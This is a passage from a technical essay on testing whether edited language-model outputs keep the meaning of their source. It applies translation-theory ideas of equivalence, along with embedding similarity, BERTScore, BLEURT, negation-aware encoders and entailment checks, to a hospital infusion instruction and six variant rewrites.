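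- **Connotative equivalence** concerns the associations that come from the choice of words, such as their register, dialect and style.
- **Text-normative equivalence** concerns the conventions for a kind of text, such as a contract or a recipe.
- **Pragmatic equivalence** concerns the intended readers and whether the text works for them.
- **Formal-aesthetic equivalence** concerns form, such as rhyme, rhythm and wordplay.

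A translation can seldom achieve all five kinds of equivalence, so Koller asked the translator to rank them for each text. Pym sees no theoretical reason for exactly five and complains that Koller said very little about how to choose the ranking. He suggests that the purpose of the translation could decide it, which works well for activation edits. The ranking leaves out the property the edit is meant to change, and the use of the text determines the order of the others. For the ward instruction, denotative and pragmatic equivalence come first and formal-aesthetic equivalence matters little.

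The table applies the five types to the six outputs from the first section. "Pragmatic" here means that a nurse who reads the output would act as the source requires.

| Output | Denotative | Connotative | Text-normative | Pragmatic | Formal-aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, faithful rewording | kept | changed, as requested | doubtful | kept | changed |
| V2, "should" | depends on the definition | slightly softer | kept | changed | kept |
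| V3, 80 | changed | kept | kept | changed | kept |
| V4, "continue" | changed | kept | kept | changed | kept |
| V5, no threshold | changed | kept | doubtful | changed | mostly kept |
| V6, added doctor | changed | kept | kept | changed | mostly kept |

V1 is doubtful under text norms because protocols don't usually begin with "Kindly note", and V5 is doubtful because they usually state a threshold. V1 clearly keeps only two of the five types, while V3 and V4 keep three each. Ranking outputs by the number of types they satisfy would therefore put V1, the only faithful output, below V3 and V4, which are dangerous, much as counting shared words did.

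Koller's definition doesn't settle whether V2 passes. V2 has the same nurse, action, infusion and threshold as the source, so a tester who takes "denotative" to cover only people, things, events and quantities would pass it, but one who also includes what the text requires would flag it. Anyone who uses the definition for checking should therefore state that obligation, permission and certainty count as content.

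A claim that an edit "preserved meaning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which aspects of meaning stayed the same. "The edited instruction keeps the actor, the action, the threshold and the obligation, and its tone may differ" is a complete claim that someone could disprove. An average cosine similarity of 0.82, like the one Tran and colleagues reported for rewritten Reddit posts, does not show which aspects were preserved.

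### The case against equivalence

Some theorists would say that the concept of equivalence is itself at fault, and that specifying the respect in which two texts are equivalent doesn't fix it. Pym summarises two objections from Mary Snell-Hornby, a leading critic. She argued that people had used the word in too many ways for it to be useful, and that it "presents an illusion of symmetry between languages". The first objection has some support, since a handbook entry published by John Benjamins, also called *Equivalence*, opens with a list of 18 types, from "dynamic" to "lexicographical".

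Snell-Hornby could object that a general test of sameness of meaning assigns a number to something nobody has defined, and that it assumes each expression has a counterpart when often there is none. Pym replies that Koller's concept was reasonably precise and concerned the use of language in particular texts, so it didn't depend on symmetry between whole languages. He also points out that theorists who do without equivalence can't say what *isn't* a translation. A check for sameness of meaning is likewise useless unless some texts can fail it.

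The lack of symmetry also causes less trouble for some texts than for others. According to the historical survey *1960s–1970s*, translation theorists of that period assumed that equivalence was attainable for official documents, manuals and news reports, because the translator could rely on reference to real objects, people and events. The ward instruction is this kind of text, unlike a poem, where a change of style may leave no agreed content to check.

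Skopos theory (from the Greek for "purpose" or "aim"), which Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set out in 1984, replaces equivalence with fitness for purpose as the standard for a translation. The client's brief sets the purpose, and a good translation serves that purpose in its new setting. Rabadán Álvarez explains that equivalence becomes the exceptional case in which the purpose stays the same.

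A skopos theorist would object that a general test ignores the text's purpose. Suppose a hospital turns its protocol into a patient leaflet that reads, "The nurse will stop the drip if your blood pressure gets too low." The leaflet omits the threshold, as V5 does, so a test of sameness would flag it. But patients may not need the number, and the leaflet may be better without it.

House replies that skopos theorists never defined "function" precisely enough to test and that they reduce the original to an "offer of information", which the translator can accept or reject. Christiane Nord, a later skopos theorist, tried to limit this freedom with a principle of loyalty, which makes translators morally responsible for respecting the author's intentions. Ordinary expectations seem to support House's view. She informally interviewed thirty German speakers with no professional training in translation,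 and they thought of a translation as reproducing another text with comparable value. People who ask a model to make a letter more polite probably expect the same.

The two positions are closer on activation edits than they seem. An activation edit is meant to change one property and preserve the rest, and skopos theorists accept equivalence as the goal in that case. Their argument counts against a test with no stated purpose, but not against one that uses the text's purpose to decide which content must be preserved.

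The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that the evidence ever fixes a single correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

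The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first decide which local expression means "is the same as", and that expression might instead mean something like "belongs with". By adjusting such choices elsewhere in the language, the linguist can keep any of the three translations. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He later extended the argument to speakers of the same language, so it also applies to rewriting English as English.

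If Quine is right, no check can establish that two texts have the same meaning, because every check gathers evidence about how people use words, and more than one account of meaning fits that evidence. Noam Chomsky answered that this is normal in science. Evidence doesn't single out one theory in physics either, and few people infer that there are no physical facts. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way words combine rules out some accounts of meaning. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should be willing to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot. A defender of Quine can reply that "white" might mean "part of a white animal" in that phrase, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

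A checker doesn't need to settle this. Quine's rival translations agree in every observable use, but the source and V3 don't, since their readers would act differently at a pressure of 85. Quine's argument therefore limits only the verdict that two texts have the same meaning. A check can still show that they differ, and if it finds no difference, the checker should report only that it found none in the respects tested.

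### Back-translation

Translators' best-known practical check is back-translation. One translator puts the source into the target language, a second who hasn't seen the source translates the result back, and someone compares this version with the original. The person comparing doesn't need to know the target language, so the method appeals to researchers who use a questionnaire in many countries and to consultants who supervise Bible translations in languages they can't read.

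The main weakness of back-translation is that the second translation can hide an error in the first. Suppose the first translator renders "The nurse must not stop the infusion" with "muss nicht", the false match from the previous section, and the second translator turns "muss nicht" back into "must not". The two English texts are then identical, so the translation passes, although the German wrongly leaves the nurse free to stop.

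A match shows only that the second step reversed the first. Shifting every letter forward one place in the alphabet and then back again also restores the original, even though the text in between is unreadable as ordinary text.

Back-translation can hide an error even when the second translator makes no mistake. Suppose a depression questionnaire asks whether patients have been "feeling blue" and the first translator uses the German word "blau", which people associate with being drunk. A second translator who knows English well will recognise the idiom behind the odd German and translate it back as "feeling blue". The better the second translator is at guessing the original wording, the more errors go undetected.

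Differences in tone can disappear in back-translation even if both translators are careful. German has a familiar "du" and a polite "Sie", and both become "you" in English. A letter that addresses an elderly patient as "du" may offend her, but its back-translation will look fine. Back-translation into English is therefore poor at detecting the changes that a politeness edit makes.

Back-translation also raises false alarms. V1 could easily be the back-translation of a flawless German version, because the second translator may choose "halt" over "stop" and "drip" over "infusion". If the English comes back with 80 in place of 90, the comparison doesn't show which translator made the error. Someone who reads both languages then has to check the German against the original, which they could have done without the back-translation.

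An edited output could be checked in a similar way, by having a model rewrite the polite text in plain language and comparing the result with the source. This check has the same weakness. Given V2, the model may well write "must", because ward protocols usually use that word. The restored sentence would then match the source exactly, even though the staff received "should".

### Tests on readers

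In *The Theory and Practice of Translation* (1969), Nida and Charles Taber developed Nida's idea of equal effect into a programme of testing. Nichols (1996) reports in *Translating the Bible* that they thought judging a translation must involve comparing how the original readers understood the source with how the average new reader understands the translation. The original readers could no longer be asked, so Nida and Taber accepted a "presumed" understanding for them. Nichols considers equivalence in this sense impossible to measure.

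What translators can test is the new readers' side, and Nida and Taber recommended several ways of doing it. In a cloze test, the tester deletes words at regular intervals and asks readers to fill the gaps. The more words they restore, the more predictable the text is, and predictable texts tend to be easier to read. With every fifth word missing, the source instruction becomes:

"The nurse must stop ___ infusion if the pressure ___ below 90."

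The missing words are "the" and "falls", and V2, V3 and V4 have the same words missing in the same places. Readers would probably fill the gaps about equally well in all four, even though one makes the instruction optional, one moves the threshold and one reverses the action.

Retelling, in which one person hears a passage and tells it to someone else in their own words, checks content more directly. BT Training Hub's manual *Other Checking Methods* advises Bible translators to note whatever the person omits or gets wrong, because the translation may be unclear there. Different words with the same meaning are welcome, since they may be more natural than the translator's. In the manual's reading test, someone reads the translation aloud while the checker notes where they pause or stumble.

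These tests show whether a text is clear and natural, but a clear text can be wrong. V3 passes both tests if a nurse reads it aloud without pausing and retells it accurately, including the 80. For one stage of testing, BT Training Hub's *A Clear Translation* tells checkers not to compare the translation with its source, which is sensible if another stage makes that comparison. House objects that such reader tests largely ignore the source and so can't show how a translation relates to it. She judges that even the most imaginative ones failed to capture something as complex as quality.

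Retelling tests content if the checker compares the retold version with the source. V3 would then fail on the number and V5 on the missing threshold. V2 might still pass, because people who retell an instruction often say "you stop the infusion if..." and leave out both "must" and "should". The tester therefore has to ask readers whether they think the action is compulsory.

### Matching the check to the type

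Each of Koller's types of equivalence requires a different kind of evidence. The table lists checks that could in principle provide it. Later sections examine some of them.

| Type of equivalence | What to ask about the two texts | Kinds of check that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Denotative | Do they describe and require the same things under the same conditions? | entailment in both directions, questions with answers fixed by the source, error marking by people, back-translation between languages |
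| Connotative | Do they have the same tone, register and associations? | ratings of tone by people or an LLM judge, style classifiers |
| Text-normative | Do both follow the conventions for this kind of text? | review by someone who works with such texts, checklists of required terms and parts |
| Pragmatic | Do the intended readers understand and do the same things? | comprehension questions for those readers, retelling compared with the source, observing readers carry out the instruction |
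| Formal-aesthetic | Do they share structure, rhythm or wordplay? | lexical overlap, counts of lines or syllables, judgement by literary readers |

The table has no row for embedding similarity because a single score for two whole texts can depend on subject, tone and wording together, so a high score doesn't show which of them matched.

LLM judges and human raters can provide evidence for any row, but only if their instructions name the type of equivalence. If the instructions ask only whether two texts "mean the same", raters may disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may pass V2 because the nurse does the same thing in both texts, while another may fail it because she is no longer required to do it.

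## Similarity scores from embeddings

The easiest automatic check is to compare embeddings. An encoder model turns the source and the edited output into one vector each, called an embedding, and a short program calculates how similar the two vectors are. Nobody has to write questions or read the texts. Tran and colleagues' SBERT cosine works this way, and so do quality checks in several widely used software packages.

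### From two texts to one number

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives a common version of the calculation. The example below applies it to "Stop the infusion now" and "Continue the infusion now". The vectors are made up and have two entries each, whereas real encoders often use a thousand or more.

1. The encoder computes a vector for each token in its context. Suppose "stop" gets (1, 7), "continue" gets (5, 3), and the other three words get (4, 3), (3, 3) and (4, 3) in both texts.
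2. Pooling averages the vectors of each text, which gives (3, 4) for "Stop the infusion now" and (4, 3) for "Continue the infusion now".
3. Normalising divides each average by its length, which is 5 in both cases. The results are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).
4. The program multiplies these two vectors entry by entry and adds the products: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
5. It compares 0.96 with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the pair passes.

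Steps 3 and 4 together are the cosine of the two pooled vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the entries in position k, and ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The vectors for "stop" and "continue" have a cosine of only 0.63, but averaging each of them with the same three neighbours raises the result to 0.96. In a longer text, one changed word counts for even less. (In a real encoder the change would also shift the vectors of the neighbouring words, which the example leaves out.)

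The threshold is usually a constant chosen in advance. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists some defaults. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. LangChain, a similar toolkit, uses a threshold of 0.95 to treat a document as redundant.

Similarity thresholds don't carry over from one encoder to another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, meaning they shared at most a topic. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 encoders gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject almost all of these pairs with most encoders but accept many of them with E5.

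### BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

Pooling blends all the words of a text into one vector. BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the words individually. Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, describe its matching as greedy: each token goes with whichever token in the other text has the most similar vector, even if that token already has a partner. If the source has token vectors x₁ to xₘ and the output has y₁ to yₙ, the score is

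R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall (R) is low if parts of the source have no counterpart in the output, and precision (P) is low if the output contains extra material. F combines the two.

Suppose a word scores 1 when the other text repeats it and 0.8 otherwise. V4, which tells the nurse to continue the infusion, repeats eleven of the source's twelve words, counting each "the" separately. Its R and P are both (11 + 0.8)/12, so F is 0.98. V1, the faithful rewording, repeats six of the twelve, so R is (6 + 6 × 0.8)/12 = 0.90. Six of V1's seventeen words come from the source, so P is (6 + 11 × 0.8)/17 = 0.87, and F is 0.89, which is lower than the score of the dangerous V4.

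Assuming that "stop" and "continue" match as well as "stop" and "halt" is a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, because encoders learn from the contexts words appear in, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Even if "stop" and "continue" scored 0, V4 would score 0.92.

Zeidler and colleagues consider BERTScore poor at capturing word order and how words combine. It can also give credit to text unrelated to the task. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs, which did not depend on the recordings, still got appreciable BERTScores.

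BLEURT and COMET are trained metrics, and both come from research on machine translation. As Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) explain in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, BLEURT feeds a reference text and a candidate into BERT, a small language model, and turns the resulting vector h into a score:

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the language model itself until the scores are close to the ones people gave the same translations. COMET is also trained on human ratings, but its input includes the text in the original language as well. A variant called COMET-QE doesn't use the reference. A tester applying BLEURT to an edited output would use the source text in place of the reference.

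These metrics can learn that some words matter more than others, which neither cosine similarity nor BERTScore does explicitly. But they learn it from the errors in the rated translations, which probably include few fluent sentences where "must" has become "should". Negation is more common, yet Anschütz and colleagues show a negated sentence to which BLEURT-20, a widely used version, still gives a score of 0.67.

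### Why a reversal can outscore a faithful rewording

People usually reverse an instruction by changing or adding a word or two, but they change most of the words when they restate it. A standard measure of shared wording is the Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. By this measure too, V4 (9/11 = 0.82) is closer to the source than V1 (4/21 = 0.19).

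Training adds to the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. Each word in "I go to school" has nearly the same words around it in "I do not go to school". "Hot" and "cold" also appear among nearly the same words.

In one example, Cao used nine encoders to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. People had rated the two headlines 0.96 for similarity. Eight encoders scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One encoder, gte-base, gave 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation.

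*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports an even odder case with a long sentence about research grants. When "may be available" was changed to "may very well be available", the original and edited sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.96 under the SONAR encoder. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

The same pattern appears in averages. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) took sentences containing words from a chosen set of 1,200, generated variations on them, and measured the angle between the embeddings of each original and its variation. With SBERT, adding a negation turned the embedding by 38 degrees on average, and paraphrasing turned it by 43. Paraphrasing moved the embedding further than negation in six of the seven models, including all five large language models. The exception was SimCSE, where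 the two angles were almost equal.

Sharing a topic, like sharing wording, can keep the similarity score high when meanings differ. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact, for example from "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is Madrid". Over 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose sentence encoder gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, even though the two answers in each pair contradicted each other.

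A researcher who edits activations might prefer to compare the model's own internal vectors, since they are already available. Hoche and colleagues also tested this method and found a mean similarity of 0.87 between contradictory answers that ended in the same words, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". They found different weaknesses in NLI models.

### Separating meaning from wording

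A test that compares V4 with V1 can't show whether an encoder is blind to the reversal or merely more affected by wording, because the two texts differ in both respects. Frias built a set of texts that varies them separately. His 2 × 2 design crosses meaning (same or opposite) with lexical overlap (high or low). Applied to the ward instruction, it would look like this:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
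|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | The nurse must halt the infusion if the pressure falls below 90. | V1: Kindly note that the nurse is required to halt the drip whenever the pressure drops under 90. |
| Opposite instruction | V4: The nurse must continue the infusion if the pressure falls below 90. | Kindly note that the nurse is required to keep the drip running whenever the pressure drops under 90. |

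Frias's own set has ten starting sentences for each of two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Each sentence has one variant of each type, which makes 80 pairs. He tested nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks, for 18 results.

He first imitated an ordinary test set by keeping only the reversals with many shared words and the faithful versions with few shared words. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results and never above 0.04. Nearly every reversal scored higher than nearly every faithful version, which is far worse than guessing. When he used all four types and compared only pairs with similar overlap, the AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.815. Both tests used the same encoders, so the near-zero results came from the choice of pairs.

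As a control, he also measured how well cosine separated high overlap from low overlap when the meaning was held constant. Every configuration separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.975, partly because he had set the two levels of overlap far apart. With a narrower gap, the AUROCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, but cosine still tracks these smaller differences in wording.

The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, did fairly well on the hardest comparison, which was distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks.

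The evidence for these figures is thin. Each task has only ten pairs of each type, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Only eight of the 18 results on this comparison were clearly better than guessing. Picking the best two of nine configurations after seeing the results also inflates the figures somewhat. One annotator supplied the labels, and one model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software and medicine. Frias acknowledges most of these limits and doesn't claim that the figures hold for other kinds of text.

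### A deployed check that caught nothing

Frias also audited a check already in use in an agent system, a program in which a language model carries out tasks. The check is meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions is below 0.60.

He gave the check 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, all far above the threshold. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.9608. The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so its specificity was 1 and its sensitivity was 0.

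Raising the threshold would not have helped much. Frias calculated balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A check that passes everything scores 0.5, and no threshold scored above 0.58, even when he chose the threshold using the test data.

The results also differ by type of change. The texts came from two sets, and the second was written in a separate session without access to the first. Each AUROC in the table measures how well the similarity score separates faithful rewrites from rewrites with one type of damage.

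| Type of change | Closest example | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation, such as "must" to "should" | V2 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | V3 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | V4 | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Missing constraint | V5 | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every instruction with a weakened obligation scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did. The exact values are unreliable because the first set had only five faithful rewrites and the second only ten, but the same types were worst in both. The altered instructions probably score close to their originals because "must" and "should" occur in almost the same contexts, as do 80 and 90, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

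This is a problem for politeness edits, whose most likely side effect is a weaker obligation. Frias's 56 damaged instructions all had higher cosines than the mean of 0.82 for Tran and colleagues' rewritten Reddit posts, although the two studies used different encoders.

### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias tried the repairs an engineer would probably think of first. He chose their settings using his 2 × 2 set and applied them unchanged to the two sets of rewrites from the audit. Guessing would score 0.5 in both of the following tests.

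Replacing the encoder with mxbai, one of the best two, gave 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second. The encoder could recognise a reversal among texts with matched word overlap, but this didn't help because real rewrites aren't matched that way. The best threshold also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, across the 18 combinations of configuration and task.

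Frias tried to account for overlap by fitting a formula that combines the cosine with the Jaccard overlap. It scored 0.750 on the first set. He had predicted in writing that it would reach at least 0.70 on the second, but it scored 0.533. The faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second. The formula depended on the relation between wording and meaning, which had changed between writing sessions. The score dropped similarly when an NLI model replaced the cosine.

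A team that tested the combined formula only on its own texts would have deployed it at 0.750 and got results little better than chance. Anyone developing a check for edited outputs should therefore hold out some pairs written by someone else.

### Can embeddings represent negation?

Writers often claim that embeddings can't represent negation, and their evidence often resembles that in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares 13 pairs in which one sentence negates the other, 7 pairs with opposites, and 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. All six models gave the contradictory pairs higher average cosines than the similar ones. For sent2vec, the averages were 0.967 for the negations, 0.983 for the opposites and 0.706 for the similar sentences.

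Frias thinks the common claim, which he calls folklore, plausibly came from such comparisons. Contradictory sentences that differ by one word share more wording than sentences that two authors wrote independently. In his own comparison without matched wording overlap, a reversal of meaning moved the embedding less than a full restatement did in all 180 cases. With overlap held constant, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encoders' vectors did change with the meaning, but the change was small compared with the effect of different wording.

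*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this with a different kind of model, one that embeds both images and captions. Across many concepts, the differences between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" averaged 31% of an embedding's length and pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.62 between them. "Not" therefore changes the vector in a consistent way, and the failure arises when the similarity score reduces the whole vector to one number.

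So the claim is close to true of cosine thresholds but too strong for embeddings themselves. Someone who checks real rewrites can't choose how many words a rewrite shares with its source, and a faithful polite version may share few. The distinction mainly matters to people who want to build a better check, because at least some of the information they need is already in the vectors.

### Older tests of the metrics

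Researchers noticed these problems well before activation edits became common. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) compared scores from 25 metrics, including BERTScore and BLEURT, with human ratings on separate criteria like fluency and correctness, across six tasks such as translation and summarising. Of 271 correlations, 228 were below 0.3 and only two were above 0.5.

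They then wrote 34 templates that each damage a text in one respect, for instance by changing a number or dropping a phrase. Fifteen annotators judged how serious each change was. For an original text p and its damaged version p̂, the deviation of a metric is

s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

where h is the human score and f the metric's score, both between 0 and 1. If people lower their score by 0.7 and the metric lowers its by 0.1, the deviation is −0.6. For several types of damage, the metrics disagreed clearly with the annotators.

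The larger test is *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), which contains about 31,000 translations into English from ten languages. Each has a copy with one added fault, and there are 35 types of fault. The table shows how often each metric scored the original translation above the damaged copy. For comparison, the table includes BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences.

| Metric | All faults | Critical faults only |
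|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| COMET-QE | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.1% |

In the last rows, BERTScore detects almost every error, but the test compares a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so the only difference is the error. Someone checking edited outputs doesn't have the undamaged copy, so this result doesn't show that BERTScore would do as well there. BERTScore could score V4 just below an exact copy of the source, which would count as a success in DEMETR, and still score it above V1.

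The size of the drop in score is more informative. Karpinska and colleagues divided the drop from a given error by the drop from replacing the whole translation with an empty string. For example, if the original scores 0.95, a version with a wrong number scores 0.93 and an empty string scores 0.45, the relative drop is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. They measured a relative drop of 0.044 for wrong numbers with BERTScore. Lower-casing the sentence, which doesn't change its meaning, produced a relative drop of 0.33, so any threshold that flagged the wrong number would also flag the lower-cased sentence.

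COMET-QE scored the correct translation higher than a completely unrelated one only about half the time, and it scored sentences higher without their final full stop in 88% of cases. These figures describe versions from 2021 and 2022 and may not apply to newer ones.

### Training encoders to notice negation

If standard training makes a model score contradictory sentences as too similar, further training can lower those scores. Anschütz and colleagues collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations or similar contradictions and half paraphrases. They retrained a small version of BLEURT and the encoder MPNet on these pairs, producing NegBLEURT and NegMPNet. The table gives the relative drop on three DEMETR faults.

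| Fault | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The gain on negation is large and partly extends to opposites, so NegMPNet would have a better chance than MPNet of detecting V4. It would still be nearly useless for detecting V3, where 90 becomes 80. Training on one type of meaning change evidently does little to help a model detect others. It also lowered NegMPNet's average score on search tasks from 43.1 to 36.1, though that hardly matters to someone who only wants to compare two texts.

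Truong and colleagues wanted encoders to handle hedging as well, meaning words such as "probably" that express uncertainty. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. Their training reduces the loss

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

where q is the original sentence, p⁺ a hedged version, p⁻ a negated version and sim the cosine. With one negated version and both cosines at 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If the negated version falls to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.47. Training therefore pulls hedged versions towards the original and pushes negated ones away.

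The resulting model, HedgeMPNet, gave "Global warming is a hoax" and "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.81 for MPNet. On NevIR, a search test with contrasting queries, HedgeMPNet ranked 40.6% of items correctly. MPNet ranked 8.1% correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

Frias mentions this work as a possible basis for better checks and points out that weakening an obligation is a form of hedging. But the training seems unsuited to that purpose. The encoder learns to treat "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school", whereas a check on the ward instruction must treat "should" as a poor match for "must". Truong and colleagues' hedges mostly concern certainty, not obligation, so the effect on V2 is unknown. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that an encoder trained on hedges will give hedged versions low similarity scores.

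Cao's method leaves the encoder as it is. The cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors, and some positions may carry more information about negation than others. Cao measures how much more each position k adds to the cosine for a paraphrase than for a negation, averages this over a set of examples, and scales the averages so that the largest is 1. The result, v̄ₖ, determines the weight of the position:

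wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(a·v̄ⱼ)

The number a controls how much the weights differ. With a = 2, a position with v̄ₖ = 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one with v̄ₖ = −0.5.

Cao tested this on SemAntoNeg, where an encoder has to find the one true paraphrase among three sentences full of negations and opposites, so guessing would score 33%. Weights derived from only 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%. Weights derived from simpler negations in another dataset raised it by just over two points, so this repair, too, depends heavily on examples that resemble the texts being checked.

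Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that receives the question together with each answer. They trained it on a model's own correct and incorrect answers, so it had to attend to the fact in question instead of the general topic. They used it to estimate when a model's answers are unreliable, and it achieved a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest alternative. The idea could suit open generation with factual prompts, where the edited and unedited outputs answer the same question. It would need adapting for a rewritten instruction, which contains several facts that all matter.

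### What newer encoders achieve

Newer encoders do better on some tests. On SemAntoNeg, two older models that Cao included for comparison averaged 33%, no better than guessing. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is built on a large language model, scored 82% without re-weighting and 87% with it. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since another encoder built on a seven-billion-parameter language model scored only 59%.

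Texts with nearly identical wording are still difficult for embedding models to compare. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports that the Google encoder of that name scored between 95 and 98 on three tests of paraphrase recognition, but 61 on PAWS-X, whose sentence pairs share many words. The tests also differ in language and in the share of true paraphrases, so word overlap may not explain the whole gap.

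*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether an encoder places a statement closer to one that agrees with it than to one that contradicts it. The statements come from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did best, with 74% correct, but its accuracy fell to 57% when the contradiction was worded almost identically to the original statement. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 39% overall, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B got 22% overall and 14% on the near-identical statements, so both placed the statement closer to the contradiction more often than not. Additional training on such statements raised one encoder's accuracy on the near-identical ones from 43% to over 97%.

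High scores on standard benchmarks may also be partly due to familiar wording. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in 20 benchmark datasets, then tested encoders on the paraphrases. Average scores fell on 18 of the 20, although human raters judged the paraphrases close in meaning to the originals. A politeness edit is also a kind of paraphrase, so an encoder's published score may overstate how well it will do on edited outputs.

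Because the results are so uneven, Frias advises testing the exact encoder and settings before relying on them. For the politeness edit, a tester could write all four types of variant for each of a few dozen ward instructions, including damaged variants that replace "must" with "should" or alter numbers. A second person should write another set without seeing the first. If the AUROC for weakened obligations is near 0.5 at equal overlap, the encoder can't reliably detect V2, whatever threshold the tester chooses. It can still be used to catch outputs that have changed subject.

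## Entailment in both directions

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show whether an edit removed something or added it. Entailment can, because it has a direction. If the source entails the edited output, the output makes no claim beyond the source. If the output entails the source, it has lost none of the source's claims. When both hold, the two texts have the same truth conditions, meaning they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

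Mutual entailment is a natural test of content because truth conditions don't depend on wording. For example, V1 can pass even though it shares only four words with the source. The test covers roughly what Koller called denotative equivalence, if obligations count as part of what a text describes.

The ward instruction is a statement, true of any ward where that rule is in force. A bare command such as "Stop the infusion" is neither true nor false, so a tester first has to restate it as "You must stop the infusion". Testing instead whether anyone who obeys one text also obeys the other would miss V2, because a nurse who stops the infusion at every pressure below 90 has complied with both "must" and "should".

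### The six outputs by hand

A tester disproves an entailment by finding a situation in which the first text is true and the second false. On a ward that recommends stopping below 90 but lets nurses use their judgement, V2's "should" is true and the source's "must" is false, so V2 doesn't entail the source. The source does entail V2, because "must" is stronger than "should".

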